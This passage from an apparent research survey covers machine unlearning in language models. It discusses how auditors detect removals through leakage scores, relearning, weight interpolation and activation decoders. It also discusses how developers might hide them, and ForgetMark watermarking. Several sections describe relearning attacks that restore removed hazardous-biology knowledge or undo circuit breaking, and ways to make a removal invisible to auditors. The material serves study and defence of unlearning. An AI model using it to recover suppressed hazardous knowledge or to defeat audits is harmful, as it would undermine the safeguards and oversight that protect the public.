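These results are for Llama-2-7B on BBC news articles. The AUC values are calculated from the leakage scores and the retrained model's AUC of 0.47. The last two columns show how well the model's answers to questions about the articles match the true answers.

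| Model | PrivLeak | AUC | Answers, removed articles | Answers, retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 0.00 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.47 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient difference | +108.1% | 0.98 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | +105.8% | 0.97 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO, with a KL penalty | −95.8% | 0.02 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Gradient ascent alone | +5.2% | 0.49 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

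Gradient difference almost matches the retrained model on questions about the removed articles, but the two models can be told apart by how they respond to the articles' text. NPO with training on retained text does poorly on both the questions and the text. It still answers many of the questions, yet it assigns the articles' text a lower probability than the retrained model does.

Gradient ascent alone gets a nearly perfect privacy leakage score because it damaged the model so badly that the model can no longer answer anything, and removed and unseen articles are equally improbable under it. The measure compares two kinds of text within one model, so it doesn't test whether the model as a whole looks normal. A score of zero on questions about the removed articles is also a trace, since the retrained model scored 33.1 on them without ever being trained on those articles.

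An observer can run this attack without the original model, but needs token probabilities, candidate texts and similar texts the model can't have seen, such as later articles from the same outlet.

### Retraining can't fool someone who has the original

Someone who has both models can compare their answers to any question. Suppose the original model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.9 as Montenegro's genre and a perfectly retrained one gives it 0.1. The log-ratio is $\ln 9\approx 2.2$. For the other authors, on whom both models trained equally, it should be close to zero apart from small random differences. The comparison therefore singles out Montenegro, even though the retrained model contains no information about Montenegro.

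Every unlearning method leaves a difference that someone with both the original and the new model can find by comparing their answers. A model that has unlearned facts about Montenegro must answer some questions about it differently from the original, and the comparison shows which ones. Wu and colleagues found that exact unlearning can even make the removed text easier to extract for someone with both models.

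The developer could at best hide the change among others. Removing ten more authors as decoys would leave the observer with eleven names to choose from, but the model would also lose its knowledge of those ten authors. Adding unrelated data to the training has had mixed results as a disguise. Keeping the original model private would be much simpler, if it isn't already public.

### More training brings the knowledge back, but only in unlearned models

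An observer who has only the unlearned weights can train the model further. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) made this a clear test, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch.

Researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and used several unlearning methods to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Its accuracy on these fell to about 50%, close to that of a classifier retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned and retrained classifiers on only the retained pictures. The retrained classifier's accuracy on the 500 airplane pictures stayed at about 50%, while that of several unlearned classifiers rose to nearly 100%.

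This worked only with unusual pictures. A retrained classifier recognizes typical airplanes almost perfectly even if it has never seen those particular pictures, so there is nothing to recover. Facts about an invented author should behave like the unusual pictures, because a model can't infer Montenegro's genre from general knowledge.

The test works best for someone with the developer's own data. When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on new pictures of the same kind instead of retained ones, the model regained less accuracy on the forgotten items. An observer also needs to know which forgotten items to check, so the test is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for forming one.

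*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same contrast for language models, where harmless fine-tuning tends to bring back forgotten content in an unlearned model but ideally wouldn't in a retrained one. Wang and colleagues saw forgotten content return after training on an unrelated reasoning task.

A developer might try to pass the test by making the removed content as hard as possible to relearn. Like forgetting, this could overshoot, leaving the model slower to learn the content than one that had never seen it. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with retrained ones after brief training on the forgotten class. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one, and on celebrity faces every one recovered more. An observer who knew how quickly a model normally learns the class for the first time could use either difference to detect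 unlearning.

Several newer methods treat slow relearning as a goal in itself. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes a model's weights with fresh random ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that less knowledge returns with its technique than with a standard method at equal levels of forgetting. Both methods help keep knowledge out of reach, but an unlearned model that leaves no trace should relearn the content as fast as a model that never learned it would learn it.

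Siddiqui and colleagues also offer a test for someone with both sets of weights. It measures accuracy along the straight line from the original weights $\theta_0$ to the unlearned ones $\theta_u$:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Performance collapses partway along the path between the weights of an original classifier and those of a retrained one. It doesn't collapse between the original and the models produced by several unlearning methods, which suggests that the developer only changed the original weights slightly. These methods also moved the weights a comparatively short distance, and their models were the easiest to restore.

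Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that push the weights further away. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the model by training on retained data. This method resisted relearning much better, but the methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

### Leaving the content out from the start

A model that never trained on a topic has no earlier knowledge of it to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to hazardous biology. Their main filter checked each document against a list of keywords. A more selective version then ran the flagged documents through a small classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

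The filtered models scored much lower on WMDP's biology questions, with no noticeable loss elsewhere. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not change those scores, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that, like RMU, disrupts activations on targeted text. Siddiqui and colleagues found roughly the same contrast in image classifiers, on a far smaller scale. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining as safeguards added afterwards.

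Filtering the training data leaves no unlearning step to detect, but the gap in the model's knowledge can still reveal which topic was removed. O'Brien and colleagues also published the unfiltered version for research, so anyone can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would be less informative, because the result would reflect everything that differed between two full training runs.

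The bigger limitation is that filtering has to happen before training. A developer can plan ahead for hazardous biology, but a novelist's deletion request arrives after the model has trained on their data. Keyword filters also remove harmless text. The strong filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training data. Filtered models can still use the missing information when it is in the prompt, which matters for safety but not for hiding the removal.

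### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

The bilingual experiment suggests another option, distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues distilled the English-only model into a *randomly initialized* model, which had no old weights that could retain Korean. The new model later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

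A developer doesn't usually have a retrained model to imitate, so the researchers distilled from ordinary unlearned models, made with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on forgotten text as uncertain as possible. In every case the fresh copy relearned the forgotten skill more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the copy depends on the quality of the unlearned model, and distillation worked less well in an arithmetic task where RMU had damaged the skills the model was supposed to keep.

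Distilling into a fresh model costs a lot of compute, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. With $N$ for random weights, its starting point is

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the unlearned model, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is a fresh one. The strongest setting was as resistant as retraining on filtered data, used 60–80% of the compute, and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. If the same share of compute applied to Llama-2-7B, removing one topic would take 110,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours. The main experiments used models with about 100 million weights, so the real figure could be quite different.

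Distillation hides only some of the traces of a removal. It breaks the student model's close link to the old weights, which should defeat the word list in *TRACE* and probably most methods that rely on weight differences. But the student learns to reproduce its teacher's outputs, including the strange ones. If the teacher answers questions about Montenegro with blank lines or unusually high uncertainty, the student will too, so the developer needs a teacher whose answers already look natural.

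### Substitute answers have to look like guesses

Training on plausible substitutes is the obvious way to get natural answers. To leave no trace, the substitutes also have to match the probabilities of a model retrained without the removed content. Suppose such a model, asked which genre a removed author writes in, would give romance a probability of 40%, mystery 30% and historical fiction 10%. A model trained to answer "romance" might give it 95%. One answer would look normal, but someone who could see token probabilities, or who asked the question many times in different words, would find an unusually strong preference for one genre, given that the author was supposedly absent from the training data. To avoid this, the developer would have to train on several alternatives in realistic proportions instead of a single wrong answer.

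Substitutes also become harder to write as the topic grows. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite thousands of biology documents with false information, in one version subtly enough that nonexperts wouldn't notice. They added these documents late in training, expecting them to strengthen the effect of filtering, but the documents often raised the models' scores on the biology questions.

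The researchers suspect that even false biology text made the models better at exploiting hints in multiple-choice questions, and that separately written documents didn't form a coherent set of beliefs. A developer could check the substitutes by hand for 20 questions about one invented author, but not for a whole science.

### Removing information from the activations

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model can in principle give natural answers while its activations still contain the removed fact. A language model turns its last activation $R$ into token scores $WR+b$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving $R$ in some direction $v$ raises all the scores equally, whatever the model encodes along $v$ has no effect on its output. A developer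 could therefore reduce the output leak to zero and leave the fact fully intact in the activations.

To see whether this happens in practice, researchers trained a small decoder on the activations at each layer of several unlearned models and had it answer questions about the removed content that it hadn't seen in training. For a news question whose answer was 2005, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder reading its layer 28 answered 2005. The same pattern appeared across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, including in RMU models, which had looked safe under simpler probes.

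Their remedy, PARS, trains the model against the best decoder it can find:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big).$$

Here $L_p$ is the set of layers to protect, $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the decoder that reads them best, and the minus sign rewards the model when that decoder does badly. After a short round of relearning on MUSE's news articles, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reciting the removed text, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist relearning.

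PARS may not hide the removal, because nothing in its loss stops it from forgetting too much, and there are signs that it does. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8 on a membership test, and five of the six models in the comparison scored between −1.8 and −6.3. PARS scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower as better, but their results include no retrained model to compare against, and a score that far from the others could be the over-forgetting that *MUSE* warns about.

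The PARS results on the news articles are roughly comparable with those in *MUSE*, because both papers used the same test set and Llama-2-7B, and their scores for the original model nearly agree. *MUSE*'s retrained model, which was never trained on the removed articles, scored 20.8 for reciting them and 33.1 for answering questions about them. The PARS model scored 0.9 and 40.1 before relearning, so it recited much less of the articles than the retrained model did but answered questions about them better.

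To avoid leaving a trace, the developer could train towards the loss that the same kind of decoder gets on newly invented authors, rather than making the decoder's loss as high as possible. This would not require a retrained model, but it would work only if the new authors were as hard to guess as the removed ones.

Making a model look as if it had never learned the removed content will be difficult to do without damaging the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* classifies forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it ruins the model's other abilities. It finds that irreversible forgetting that leaves those abilities intact is exceptionally hard to achieve, and identifies one case that seemed to qualify.

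So far, little work from 2026 aims directly at traceless unlearning. Tiwary and colleagues come close with their leakage test, but they compare subjects within one model. A stronger test would train a detector on many unlearned and retrained models, then test it on models it had not seen.

### Some people want to find a trace

Someone who asked a developer to delete their data has an interest in unlearning being detectable. If the model's answers show no knowledge of them, the model may never have trained on their data, the developer may have removed the data's influence, or the model may still contain the information without expressing it. The person wants to rule out the last possibility, but can't do so from the model's answers.

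In SVELA, one of the shared language-processing tasks at EVALITA 2026, participants had to say whether a model had retained, forgotten or never trained on facts about invented people. In their entry, *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli trained a simple classifier on statistics, such as entropy, that summarized the model's scores for possible next tokens. They measured success with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights the three categories equally.

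Their classifier scored 0.32 and 0.33 on two model sizes when it could combine several questions about a person, and 0.29 and 0.28 when it judged single facts. The official baseline scored between 0.27 and 0.29. Random guessing would score 0.33 if the three categories were equally common and somewhat less if they weren't, so the signal was at most weak.

A low combined score may reassure a developer who wants to hide a removal, but it isn't necessarily good news for the people whose data was involved. It could mean that forgotten facts look like facts the model never learned, or that they look like facts it still knows. The classifier also had examples labeled with the right category, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

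An auditor with access to the weights can run a better audit by fine-tuning the model on retained data and checking whether the forgotten facts return, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment. If they return, the removal failed. Otherwise, the auditor has some evidence of success but no proof, since other training might still revive the facts. Maini and colleagues also cite a result by Thudi and colleagues (2022) that auditing unlearning is impossible in certain scenarios, even with a complete record of the training.

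Comparing the model before and after the removal would provide the strongest evidence. But the developer would have to keep the original, and an attacker who obtained both versions could try to rebuild the removed text, as in *TRACE*. A developer could let a trusted auditor examine both models privately and then destroy the original. That would protect the removed data, but nobody could repeat the audit if new doubts arose.

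### Planting a trace on purpose

A model's owner may want a trace for a different reason. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetMark*, use unlearning to mark a model so that its owner can recognize stolen copies. They choose 100 ordinary questions that the model answers confidently and train an adapter to make it forget its own answers, while preserving its behavior on other prompts. The questions are the owner's secret. To check a suspicious model, the owner asks them and counts how many of the original answers $v_i$ now have a very low probability:

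$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathbf{1}\big[P(v_i\mid k_i)<0.001\big],$$

where $k_i$ is the question and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A version for owners who see only text checks whether the reply shares any words with the original answer. Both versions gave 100% on marked models. The cost was small, with average accuracy on 18 standard tasks falling from 64.0% to 63.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

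Merging a marked model with another model usually left the mark detectable. When Xu and colleagues merged a marked Mistral model with an unmarked one in equal parts, the success rate stayed at 100% for both merging methods they list. When the unmarked model made up 80% of the merge, the rate fell to 11% for one method and stayed at 100% for the other.

ForgetMark has the opposite goal. It must distinguish a model that unlearned certain answers from one that never learned them, even though both would give those answers a low probability. An owner who confused the two might accuse the wrong company. The researchers reduce this risk by choosing questions that most capable models can answer. An unrelated model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the chosen answers an average probability of 0.38, compared with 0.08 for answers to randomly selected questions. They also set the threshold so that unmarked models caused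 almost no false alarms. A much weaker model, or one trained mainly on other languages, might still look marked, so an owner would want to run the same questions on several models of similar ability.

Ordinary fine-tuning gradually removes the mark. It was still present for 87% of the questions after 1,000 steps of further training on chat data, 61% after 5,000 steps, and 23% after 20,000. The forgotten answers were coming back, as they did in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. A method that really erased the answers should leave a longer-lasting mark.
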